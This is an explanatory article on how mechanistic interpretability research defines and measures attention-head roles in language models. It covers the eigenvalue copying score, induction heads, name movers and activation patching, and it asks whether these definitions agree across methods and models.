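# Measuring the roles of attention heads: how interpretability research defines copying heads and other circuit components, and whether the definitions hold up

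## Attention heads, role names and measurable criteria

An attention head is a unit of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from some positions in a text to others. Large models have thousands of heads, and training does not label what each one does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, have sorted some heads into named types, such as copying heads, induction heads, previous-token heads, name movers and retrieval heads.

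Researchers give an attention head a role name when a number they compute for it is high enough. The number comes from the head's weights, from the positions it attends to, or from the change in the model's output when they intervene on the head. How informative the name is depends on which number they choose, and on whether other measurements, teams and training runs lead to the same heads.

### What one head computes

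A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. In each layer, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, blocks that process each position separately) read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

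In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on incomplete sentences. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the natural next word is "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

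Each head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The residual stream at position $i$, written $x_i$, is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small.

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for that position and every earlier one. Queries and keys have only 64 numbers.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of 64, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The outcome is the attention weight $A_{ij}$. A head "attends to" position $j$ when this weight is large.
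3. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each position and averages the values, using the attention weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

If a head at the final "to" puts nearly all its attention on "Mary", it adds roughly $W_O W_V x_{Mary}$ to the residual stream at "to".

The attention score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$, and the output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_O W_V$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it adds to the output when it attends to a given token. To show that the two are separable, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to save every attention pattern,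 then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

### From weights to a table of tokens

Both circuits operate on residual-stream vectors, whose individual numbers are hard to interpret. The embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ relate these vectors to tokens. The product $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the attention score between one token as query and another as key. The product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is a table of the same size for the OV circuit. Its entry with "Mary" as both input and output is the amount by which full attention to "Mary" raises the logit of "Mary".

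With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full. Researchers look up its largest entries or reduce it to a summary such as the eigenvalue copying score, which measures how positive the table's eigenvalues are.

The tables are exact only for a head in a simplified model with one layer and no MLPs. By layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the residual stream at "Mary" contains the outputs of nine earlier layers as well as the embedding, so a table built from the raw embedding describes the head's response to an input it never receives. Wang and colleagues partly accounted for this by feeding their heads the residual stream after the first MLP.

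### Direct logit attribution, ablation and activation patching

Other techniques measure a head while the model processes a prompt. Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum, so the final logit of "Mary" is the sum of what each component added to it, up to a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A head's share is the dot product of its output at "to" with the unembedding vector of "Mary". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each head's share further, by the source position it came from. The method measures only a head's direct effect on the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in arithmetic, found late heads in Google's Gemma that had a direct attribution of zero but acted through later MLPs, so removing them still changed the model's preference between signs.

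Ablation means replacing a head's output and measuring how much the model's performance drops. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This average preserves the information that a name appears in a certain position, but not which name it is or whether it occurs twice.

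Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another particular prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure step by step. A researcher runs the Mary and John sentence and saves the head's output, then runs a nearly identical sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John". The researcher then runs the second sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the logits shift towards "Mary", the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

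Patching from the original into the twin tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching from the twin into the original tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests only for necessity misses both. If the behaviour requires both heads, restoring just one changes nothing, so a test for sufficiency misses them.

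The result also depends on the choice of twin prompt. The swap above keeps both names in their places in the opening clause and changes only who gives the drink. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" would instead trace where the model represents the name itself. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how the prompt is corrupted or how the output is measured could lead to a different interpretation.

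### Role, criterion and cut-off

A label such as "induction head" combines a role, a criterion and a cut-off. The role is what the head is supposed to do, for example find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The criterion is a measurable quantity, and the cut-off is the value at which a head gets the label.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit criteria for labelling the 1,088 heads of five openly available Pythia models. In the task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must produce D. The labels depend on each head's average attention weights from the final token. A head counted as a previous-token head if it gave at least about 0.20 of its attention to the token before, a "sink" if it gave 0.30 to the very first token, and an induction head if it gave 0.15 to the earlier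 occurrence of the current token. Each score was then divided by its cut-off, and the highest result had to be at least 1.5 times the next highest. Halving or doubling the cut-offs changed between 7 and 35% of the labels. The conclusion that sinks are scarce in the part of the circuit common to most runs held under every such change, so a finding about types of head can be more robust than the label on any one head.

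That study's criterion for induction is also unusual. Most researchers define an induction head as one that attends one position later, to the token that *followed* the earlier occurrence, since that is the token to copy. Bayat Makou and colleagues point this out and count heads with the usual pattern separately, but the role has the same name under both criteria.

Cut-offs for induction heads vary just as much. Most use the prefix-matching score, which is a head's average attention, on repeated random tokens, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) ranks heads by this score and labels the top $k$ as induction heads, even if the model has none. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) sets its thresholds relative to uniform attention, requiring 30 times that level to label a head an induction head and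 50 times to include it in the set of heads to ablate.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) classifies a head as an induction head only if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and a copying score. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of the 1,024 heads meet both criteria. About 51 heads exceed the threshold on each score alone, so a study using only one score would have found about seven times as many induction heads.

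Whether a given score stands out from chance also depends on the context length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated heads that attend at random. To stand out from chance at the 1% level, a score had to reach 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, but only 0.16 with 16 tokens. A score of 0.3 would therefore stand out in the longer context but not in the shorter one.

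### One head, read in three ways

L9H9 in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) is one of three heads that Wang and colleagues called name movers. They claimed that it attends to a name and copies that name to the output. They measured this role by intervening on the head and by examining its attention and weights.

Wang and colleagues began with an intervention called path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect along chosen routes only. They replaced what each head sends directly to the logits with its output on a sentence with random names. Patching L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". They then examined the attention patterns. The three heads gave the correct name an average weight of 0.59, and the more attention a head paid to a name, the more its output favoured that name (a correlation above 0.81).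 To test the weights, they passed names through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head.

The weight test assumes that the head attends perfectly to the name. It doesn't show whether the head ever does so in a real sentence, which depends on the QK circuit and the outputs of earlier layers.

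Attention patterns don't show what a head writes. Wang and colleagues found two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to names as the name movers do but *lower* the logit of the name they attend to, so attention weights alone are not enough to distinguish them from name movers. A large weight may also move very little, because heads often attend to a default token with a small value vector when they find no match. Elhage and colleagues therefore scaled attention weights by the size of the value vector. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that give rise to induction heads, and the search worked less well with a score based on attention alone than with one based on the whole head.

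An intervention can show that the output depends on a head for the sentences tested, but not what the head does with its input. It can also hide a head's importance altogether. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Someone who saw only that result would conclude that L9H9, one of the three, hardly matters.

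### Independent tests and kinds of agreement

Readers can judge any such label by asking whether anyone tested the head with a measurement other than the one used to select it, and whether repeated studies agree on the label, and in what sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar line between causal validity, meaning that a component is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and specific to it, and stability, meaning that a finding survives a change of random seed, settings or wording.

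L9H9's role was tested independently of how the head was selected. An intervention was used to select it, and its attention and weights could then have failed to fit the role. When a head is selected for its high prefix-matching score, measuring that score again adds no evidence. The speech-recognition study that takes the top $k$ heads does add another kind of evidence, by blocking those heads' attention to the audio input and comparing the rise in transcription errors with the rise from blocking random heads in the same layers. Such a test is unnecessary if the criterion defines the role, as operationalism would have it, but if the criterion is only a sign of the role, its construct validity is open to doubt.

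Agreement can mean that different methods find the same head in the same network. Every copy of GPT-2 small has the same weights, so L9H9 is the same head for any team that studies it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, tests for this kind of agreement by running six search algorithms on GPT-2 small and comparing the top-scoring heads with the published IOI list.

The same role can also turn up in another network, but the head's number doesn't help to identify it there. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect two training runs that differ only in their random starting point to put the same function in L3H1 (layer 3, head 1). Trott proposes other properties that might correspond across networks: the function itself, the depth at which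 it appears, the stage of training at which it forms, its connections to other heads, and its region in the space of weights. Two networks can match on some of these but not others.

Finally, agreement can mean that another criterion classifies the same head the same way. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) correlates a score computed from a head's weights, without input text, with the usual attention-based induction score. Across four models, the correlation ranges from −0.55 to −0.74. Strong induction heads have low weight scores, but so do many heads that are not induction heads, so the weight score is more useful for ruling out induction heads than for finding them.

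A high percentage of agreement between two criteria can be misleading when few heads meet either one. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced their criterion for induction with the usual one, 86.9% of heads kept their label. But only about 27 of the 1,088 heads count as induction heads under their original criterion, and 100 under the usual one. Two lists of those lengths with no heads in common would still agree on 88% of heads, because most heads would appear on neither list.

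Jaccard overlap is the number of heads that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so it ignores heads that both lists leave out. Suppose one team lists L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 as name movers, and another lists L9H9, L10H0, L10H6 and L11H2. They share two heads out of five, an overlap of 0.4. Across all 144 heads in the model, the teams agree on 141, or 98%, but 139 of those are heads that neither team listed.

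An overlap still has to be compared with what chance would produce, because large sets overlap by accident. The problem is greatest for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for one behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits for the IOI task that share 64.2% of their components. Each contains around 70% of the available components, and two random selections of that size would share about 54%. Connections are far more numerous, so chance accounts for much less of their overlap. The formula in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives an expected overlap of 0.3% for two random sets of 200 from the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The same two IOI circuits share 4.1% of their connections.

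## Copying heads and the eigenvalues of their weights

A copying head attends to a token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Elhage and colleagues proposed a numerical criterion for this role after examining the largest entries in the QK and OV tables of small language models with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs. Most heads raised the logit of the token they attended to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. These heads attended only to tokens that could plausibly come next, so they copied a word only into places where it might fit.

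Some of the copying was less literal. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph the tokeniser splits it into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predicted "alph". A person reading the table would probably call that copying, although the input and output tokens differ.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would detect copying. They reasoned that copying means mapping a vector to itself, and that eigenvalues describe how a matrix maps vectors to themselves.

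### Positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying

The OV table is the matrix $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$. Column $j$ lists how much full attention to token $j$ adds to each logit. An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of weights $v$, one per token, that $M$ multiplies by a single factor $\lambda$, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. This factor is the eigenvalue.

If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, a weighted mix of tokens raises the logits of those same tokens in the same proportions. Roughly, the tokens form a group whose members raise one another's logits. Elhage and colleagues give examples of both broad groups, such as all plural words, and narrow ones, such as the versions of one word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative weights, so they describe two opposed groups, such as male words and female words. Tokens in each group raise the logits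 of their own group and lower those of the other.

A negative eigenvalue means the mix of tokens lowers its own logits. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and indicate a rotation, in which one mix raises the logits of a different mix.

Elhage and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of OV tables with those of Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The eigenvalues of Ginibre matrices are spread symmetrically around zero, and many are complex. The OV tables of untrained models had about the same eigenvalue distribution, but in trained models many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues.

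The eigenvalue copying score reduces the whole set to one number:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are real and positive, −1 if all are real and negative, and 0 if their real parts sum to zero. The imaginary parts of complex pairs cancel in the numerator but still add to the denominator, so rotation moves the score closer to zero. The tutorial for TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, gives this formula and calls it "a bit of a hack" that works well in practice.

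The smaller a random head is, the further its score tends to be from zero. For a 64-by-64 matrix of independent standard normal numbers, the sum of the eigenvalues has a standard deviation of 8, while their absolute values add up to about 340. The score therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.02. For a 4-by-4 matrix, the same calculation gives roughly 0.4, so a very small head can get a high score by chance.

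Elhage and colleagues plotted a histogram of the scores in a one-layer model and judged that 10 of its 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. They reached the same conclusion when they read the tables by hand. Because each head has 64 dimensions, high scores in so many heads are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used the score on a far smaller model, with one layer, two heads and a vocabulary of six names and two special tokens. The model had no MLPs or normalisation, and it learned a symbolic version of the IOI task perfectly. Adhikari labelled the first head a copying head because its OV eigenvalues indicated amplification without rotation or inversion. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the head has only four dimensions, but Adhikari also found that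 the direction of the head's output at the final token was closest to the sum of the two names' directions, as expected if the head copied both names.

The task is to choose between the two names, so copying both doesn't solve it. In Adhikari's model, the second head supplied most of the difference between the right name and the wrong one. A single-head version also had an OV circuit in which each name raised its own logit, but the head attended to both names about equally, and the model gave each a probability of about 0.5.

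### Computing the score from a small matrix

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 by 50,000 table directly would be very slow, but the table is the product of two thin matrices. Let $A = W_U W_O$, which is 50,000 by 64, and let $B = W_V W_E$, which is 64 by 50,000. Then $M = AB$, while the product in the other order, $BA$, is only 64 by 64.

The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ not zero, and let $u = Bv$. Then $u$ is not zero, because $Au = \lambda v$ is not zero. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by $B$ gives $BAu = \lambda u$, so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$. The other 49,936 or more eigenvalues of the large table are zero and add nothing to either sum in the score. With this shortcut, TransformerLens scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a few seconds.

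Reversing the order of multiplication works for eigenvalues and for the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), but it gives wrong answers for the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Elhage and colleagues later discovered that their software had reversed the order for the Frobenius norm too. They published a correction to the one affected diagram, which showed how heads in successive layers combine.

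The factorisation also limits how precisely a head can copy. The head reduces each token to 64 numbers before writing its output, so it can't treat 50,000 tokens independently. Raising the logit of one token will usually also raise the logits of tokens with similar values in those 64 dimensions, which fits the pattern Elhage and colleagues saw in the tables.

### Two matrices on which the criteria disagree

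Elhage and colleagues doubted that their score captured everything people might mean by copying. They argued that every copying matrix has positive eigenvalues, but that some matrices with positive eigenvalues don't copy, because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. One alternative they named uses the diagonal of the table, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. The other counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version of this count accepts a token if its own logit is among the $k$ most raised, to allow for variants of the same word.

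A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to separate the three criteria. Take these two OV tables:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $M_1$ are 4 and 1, so its score is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 1, the maximum. Yet its second column is (5, −1), so attending to token 2 lowers the logit of token 2 by 1 and raises that of token 1 by 5. The first column is (6, −2), so attending to token 1 also favours token 1. Few people would call this copying, because the head favours token 1 whichever token it attends to.

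This can happen because the eigenvectors, (5, −2) with eigenvalue 4 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1, are only about 23 degrees apart. Token 2 by itself, written (0, 1), equals one third of the first vector minus five thirds of the second. In the position for token 2, these two parts contribute −2/3 and +5/3, which add up to 1. The matrix multiplies the first part by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, giving −8/3 + 5/3 = −1. Both eigenvalues are positive, but the result is negative because the larger one magnifies the negative part until the positive part no longer outweighs it.

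The eigenvalues of $M_2$ are 3, for the mix (1, 1), and −1, for the mix (1, −1), so its score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Both diagonal entries are positive because each token raises its own logit by 1. But each token raises the other token's logit by 2, so attending to a token pushes the model towards predicting the other one.

| Criterion | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue copying score | 1 | 0.5 |
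| Tokens that raise their own logit | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tokens that raise themselves most | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

$M_1$ scores higher than $M_2$ on the eigenvalue score but lower on the count of positive diagonal entries. If "copying" means that attending to a token makes that token the more likely prediction, the third criterion matches the role most closely, and by that criterion $M_2$ never copies. The name copy score, a weight test that Wang and colleagues ran on name movers, applies the same idea to names only.

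The criteria are still related because the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues always equals its trace, as Elhage and colleagues point out. For $M_1$, 4 + 1 = 6 − 1, and for $M_2$, 3 − 1 = 1 + 1. The numerator of the eigenvalue score is therefore the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits, and the score is positive exactly when they do so on average. This gives a precise meaning to Elhage and colleagues' description of the score as showing that a matrix copies "on average".

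This link weakens the argument that the score is supported by its agreement with the other definitions. A head with a positive score must have a positive average on the diagonal, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. The score's agreement with reading the tables by hand is better evidence, because it doesn't follow from the algebra. An average can also hide what most tokens do. If 1,000 tokens raised their own logits by 50 and the other 49,000 lowered theirs by 1, the average would still be positive, although 98% of the vocabulary would fail the diagonal test.

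Another weakness of the score is that it can change without any change in the model's predictions. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every entry in a column has no effect on them. Subtracting 1.5 from every entry of $M_2$ changes its eigenvalues to 0 and −1, lowers its score from 0.5 to −1, and makes both diagonal entries negative. The third criterion compares entries within a column, so its result doesn't change. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by subtracting each column's average before they compute the score, but this doesn't help with $M_1$, which still scores 1.

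### Copying something other than a token

Elhage and colleagues raised a different doubt, about what counts as copying. In models slightly larger than the ones in their paper, they often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helped the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. These heads do not copy individual tokens, but Elhage and colleagues thought the heads were copying "in some very meaningful sense".

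The three criteria treat such a head differently. An eigenvector can contrast male words with female words, so a head that copies gender can have large positive eigenvalues. Its diagonal entries may also be positive, because "queen" is one of the female words that "queen" raises. The third criterion fits copying of tokens best, but it is the most likely to miss copying of a property. For example, "queen" may raise "she" more than it raises "queen", and the head would then fail this criterion.

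*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* supports this distinction with ablations in Llama-2-7b. Removing one set of heads destroyed the model's ability to repeat nonsense strings but did less damage to tasks that depend on meaning. Removing another set sharply reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Both sets carry information forward from earlier text, but a criterion based on whether a token raises its own logit describes only the first set.

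Elhage and colleagues kept using the eigenvalue score for the rest of their paper, including in their check on induction heads, but they treated it as a working criterion for copying rather than proof of it.

### What breaks in deeper models

An OV table built from raw embeddings omits what earlier layers add to a later head's input, and those additions sometimes matter more than the token's embedding.

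In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". (Features here are directions in the model's internal vectors that researchers can match to a concept.) When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They could not have predicted this from the embedding of "a" alone. The example concerns where a head attends, but the OV circuit reads the same vector, so the column for "a" in an OV table can also fail to show what a later head writes.

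Luger and colleagues look for copying in features instead of raw tokens. For a head that links rhyming lines in a poem, they split the output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one at the position receiving the information. The strongest pair matched a feature for "the current token is a newline" with one for predicting a newline. This shows copying at one pair of positions but doesn't give the head a score. A single score could be misleading, since another head in the same model had three unrelated behaviours: it linked the two halves of years, the pieces of long words, and successive newlines.

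A simpler option is to leave out the embeddings and compute the eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$ alone. This measures whether the head writes a vector back in the direction it read it from. The TransformerLens tutorial computes both versions for GPT-2 small and finds a high but imperfect correlation, with a few outlying heads that its author could not explain. The shorter version avoids the assumption that heads read raw embeddings, but it still assumes that a direction means the same thing when a head reads it as when a later component reads the head's output. Elhage and colleagues warn that even the embedding and unembedding matrices should not be expected to be inverses of each other.

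Layer normalisation adds a further complication. Each time a layer reads a vector from the residual stream, this step subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Researchers can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. In the first layer they can also apply the division to each embedding in advance, since each token always enters with the same vector. In later layers the divisor depends on the context, so the size of a token's effect can vary between sentences and no single table covers every case.

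Rescaling multiplies the columns of the table by different positive amounts, which can change the eigenvalues considerably even though it can't change the sign of what a head writes. If normalisation shrank the first column of $M_1$ to a seventh of its size and left the second alone, the score would fall from 1 to about −0.09. The signs on the diagonal and the token that each column raises most would stay the same, so the eigenvalue score is the only one of the three criteria that this rescaling affects.

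Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, worked with larger models and dropped the eigenvalue criterion, writing that the analysis of weights and eigenvalues becomes "much more complicated" in large models with MLPs. They instead defined copying by behaviour on random tokens, where the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Measuring this on a running model uses the vectors the head actually receives, with normalisation included. But a head can raise the right logit without carrying the token's identity from the attended position. For example, the head described by $M_1$ would pass whenever it attended to token 1.

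### Swapping the name a head reads

A more direct test is to change the token at the position a head reads from and see whether the head's effect on the output changes to match. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression* with Pythia models early in training. For a period, these models give the repeated name in IOI sentences a higher probability than the correct one, choosing "John" over "Mary" in the Mary and John example. At its worst point, the released 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 31.7% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads were copying the repeated name to the output.

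To select the heads, they first replaced each head's output in turn. They kept the heads whose replacement increased both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the repeated name and an unrelated third name. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, then kept the selection fixed for all later tests. The selection contained 21 of the 144 heads in the released 160M model, 12 of 144 in a separately trained model of the same size, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model.

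Next, using new names and sentence templates, they replaced the output of every head in the set at the final token with that head's average output over prompts in which no name occurred twice. This shifted the difference between the correct and repeated names' logits in favor of the correct name by 0.180 to 0.804, depending on the model. The heads were therefore contributing to the error, but this result alone doesn't show that they copied a name, since they could have raised the repeated name's logit for some other reason.

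The swap tests for copying. Suppose "John" fills both subject positions in a sentence. Dahiya and Blondin made a second sentence with the other name, "Mary", in the earlier position and "John" still in the later one. They then ran the original sentence, replacing only the selected heads' value vectors at the earlier position with those from the second sentence. If the heads carry a name from the earlier position, the logit of "John" should fall and that of "Mary" should rise.

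| Pythia model | Heads in the set | Change in original name's logit | Change in substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, released | 21 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 160M, separately trained | 12 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 410M | 17 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

In all four models, the original name lost about as much as the substituted name gained. The correct name's lead over both the repeated name and the unrelated name grew in every model, by 0.212 to 0.972, with 95% intervals above zero. This is strong evidence that the sets carry the identity of a name. The test avoids the problems with deeper models because it uses value vectors from real sentences rather than raw embeddings.

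The swap measures the combined effect of a set of 12 to 22 heads, whereas eigenvalue scores are used to label heads one at a time. It therefore establishes copying by the set as a whole, and Dahiya and Blondin allow that individual heads within a set may have different roles. The modified values also pass through the rest of the network, so a head in layer 2 could contribute by moving a name to another position, from which a later head copies it to the output.

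Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether replacing similar heads would improve the logit difference as much. For both 160M models, they built 200 comparison sets of heads from the same layers, matched on attention to the names, output size and other properties, and repeated the replacement with averages. In the released model, replacing the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.092, while no comparison set improved it by more than 0.056. In the separately trained model, the selected set's improvement of 0.319 barely exceeded the best comparison set's 0.316. The choice of heads clearly mattered in the first model, but the evidence is much weaker in the second. These comparisons measured how much the heads lowered the logit difference, not whether their effect followed a swapped name.

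The effect of the selected heads also changed with training. At later checkpoints, replacing them helped much less, and not always, and in the released 160M model the heads eventually became useful. Whether a head copies is a separate question from whether its copying improves the model's answers, so a criterion based on harm could pick different heads at different checkpoints.

Dahiya and Blondin also used a check closer to the older criteria. At each model size, they took the five heads that most strongly favoured the repeated name by direct logit attribution. They examined whether each head attended to that name and whether its value and output weights mapped the name's internal representation towards the same name's logit. All five heads passed in the 410M and 1B models, and four passed in the released 160M model. The five heads at 160M all belong to the set of 21 that the interventions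 had selected, so one head in that set failed the check, although the set as a whole passed the swap.

Dahiya and Blondin do not treat passing this check as proof of a causal role. They argue that a head's output can decode as copying even if the decoded direction does not drive the model's behaviour. In their supporting experiment, they removed a direction from the residual stream of the 160M model at the second mention of the repeated name. This direction indicated whether the name had appeared before, so it was a plausible cause of the model's preference for the repeated name. But accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when they subtracted the direction once, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much, while subtracting random directions had almost no effect. They did not perform the same removal on the copying direction of an individual head, so their warning about copying heads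 is an analogy from this result.

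## Induction heads, defined once by mechanism and once by behaviour

An induction head is a copying head whose output depends on context. It copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Researchers write this rule as [A][B]…[A] → [B], where A and B are any two tokens.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and described them by the computation in their weights. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues wanted to find induction heads in much larger models. They could not trace the weights in those models, so they defined the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They conceded that the earlier work had been "a bit vague" about the definition. It had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had called the heads in that cluster induction heads.

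### Two heads that complete a repeated pattern

Take the sequence "lamp seven blue lamp seven blue", and suppose a model has read the first five tokens and must predict the sixth.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 3 now holds two facts: its own token is "blue", and the token before it was "seven".
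2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, "seven".
3. The induction head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Each key therefore describes the token one place back, and the key at position 3 stands for "seven".
4. The query matches that key, so the head attends to position 3. Its OV circuit reads the token there and raises the logit of "blue".

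The shifted key in step 3 makes the rule possible. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output feeds a later head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values.

If the previous-token head always attends exactly one place back, it adds the following amount to the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$:

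$$t_i^T\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, W_O^{prev} W_V^{prev}\, W_E$$

Here $t_i$ is a list with a one at token $i$'s place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, and "prev" marks the weights of the previous-token head. $W$ is another table with a row and a column for every token. Induction requires $W$ to give higher scores to pairs of identical tokens, so it is the QK counterpart of a copying matrix.

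Suppose $W$ has 4 in every diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, and nothing else affects the scores. At position 5, the softmax gives position 3 a weight proportional to $e^4$, about 54.6, and each of the other four positions a weight proportional to 1, so 93% of the head's attention goes to "blue".

A single layer of ordinary heads can't follow this rule, because a head computes its score from the two tokens it compares and has no access to the token before either of them. Olsson and colleagues tested this with "smeared key" models, in which each key mixes in the key of the previous position, replacing the previous-token head. Induction heads form during an abrupt change early in training. A one-layer model with smeared keys went through this change, while an ordinary one-layer model did not.

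### The composition score and the eigenvalue plot

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of an earlier head's output a later head reads. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the double bars with the subscript $F$ denote the Frobenius norm. The score is 0 if head 2 ignores everything head 1 writes, and it can't exceed 1. Two unrelated random matrices score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the size of the residual stream, which comes to 0.04 for 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score they measured for random matrices, and most pairs of heads fell below it.

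In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, between a single first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the upcoming token. The second-layer heads still did this when the model was run on a random sequence repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics can't help. Elhage and colleagues used this test in 2021 to check a theory about the heads, and in 2022 the same kind of test became the definition of an induction head.

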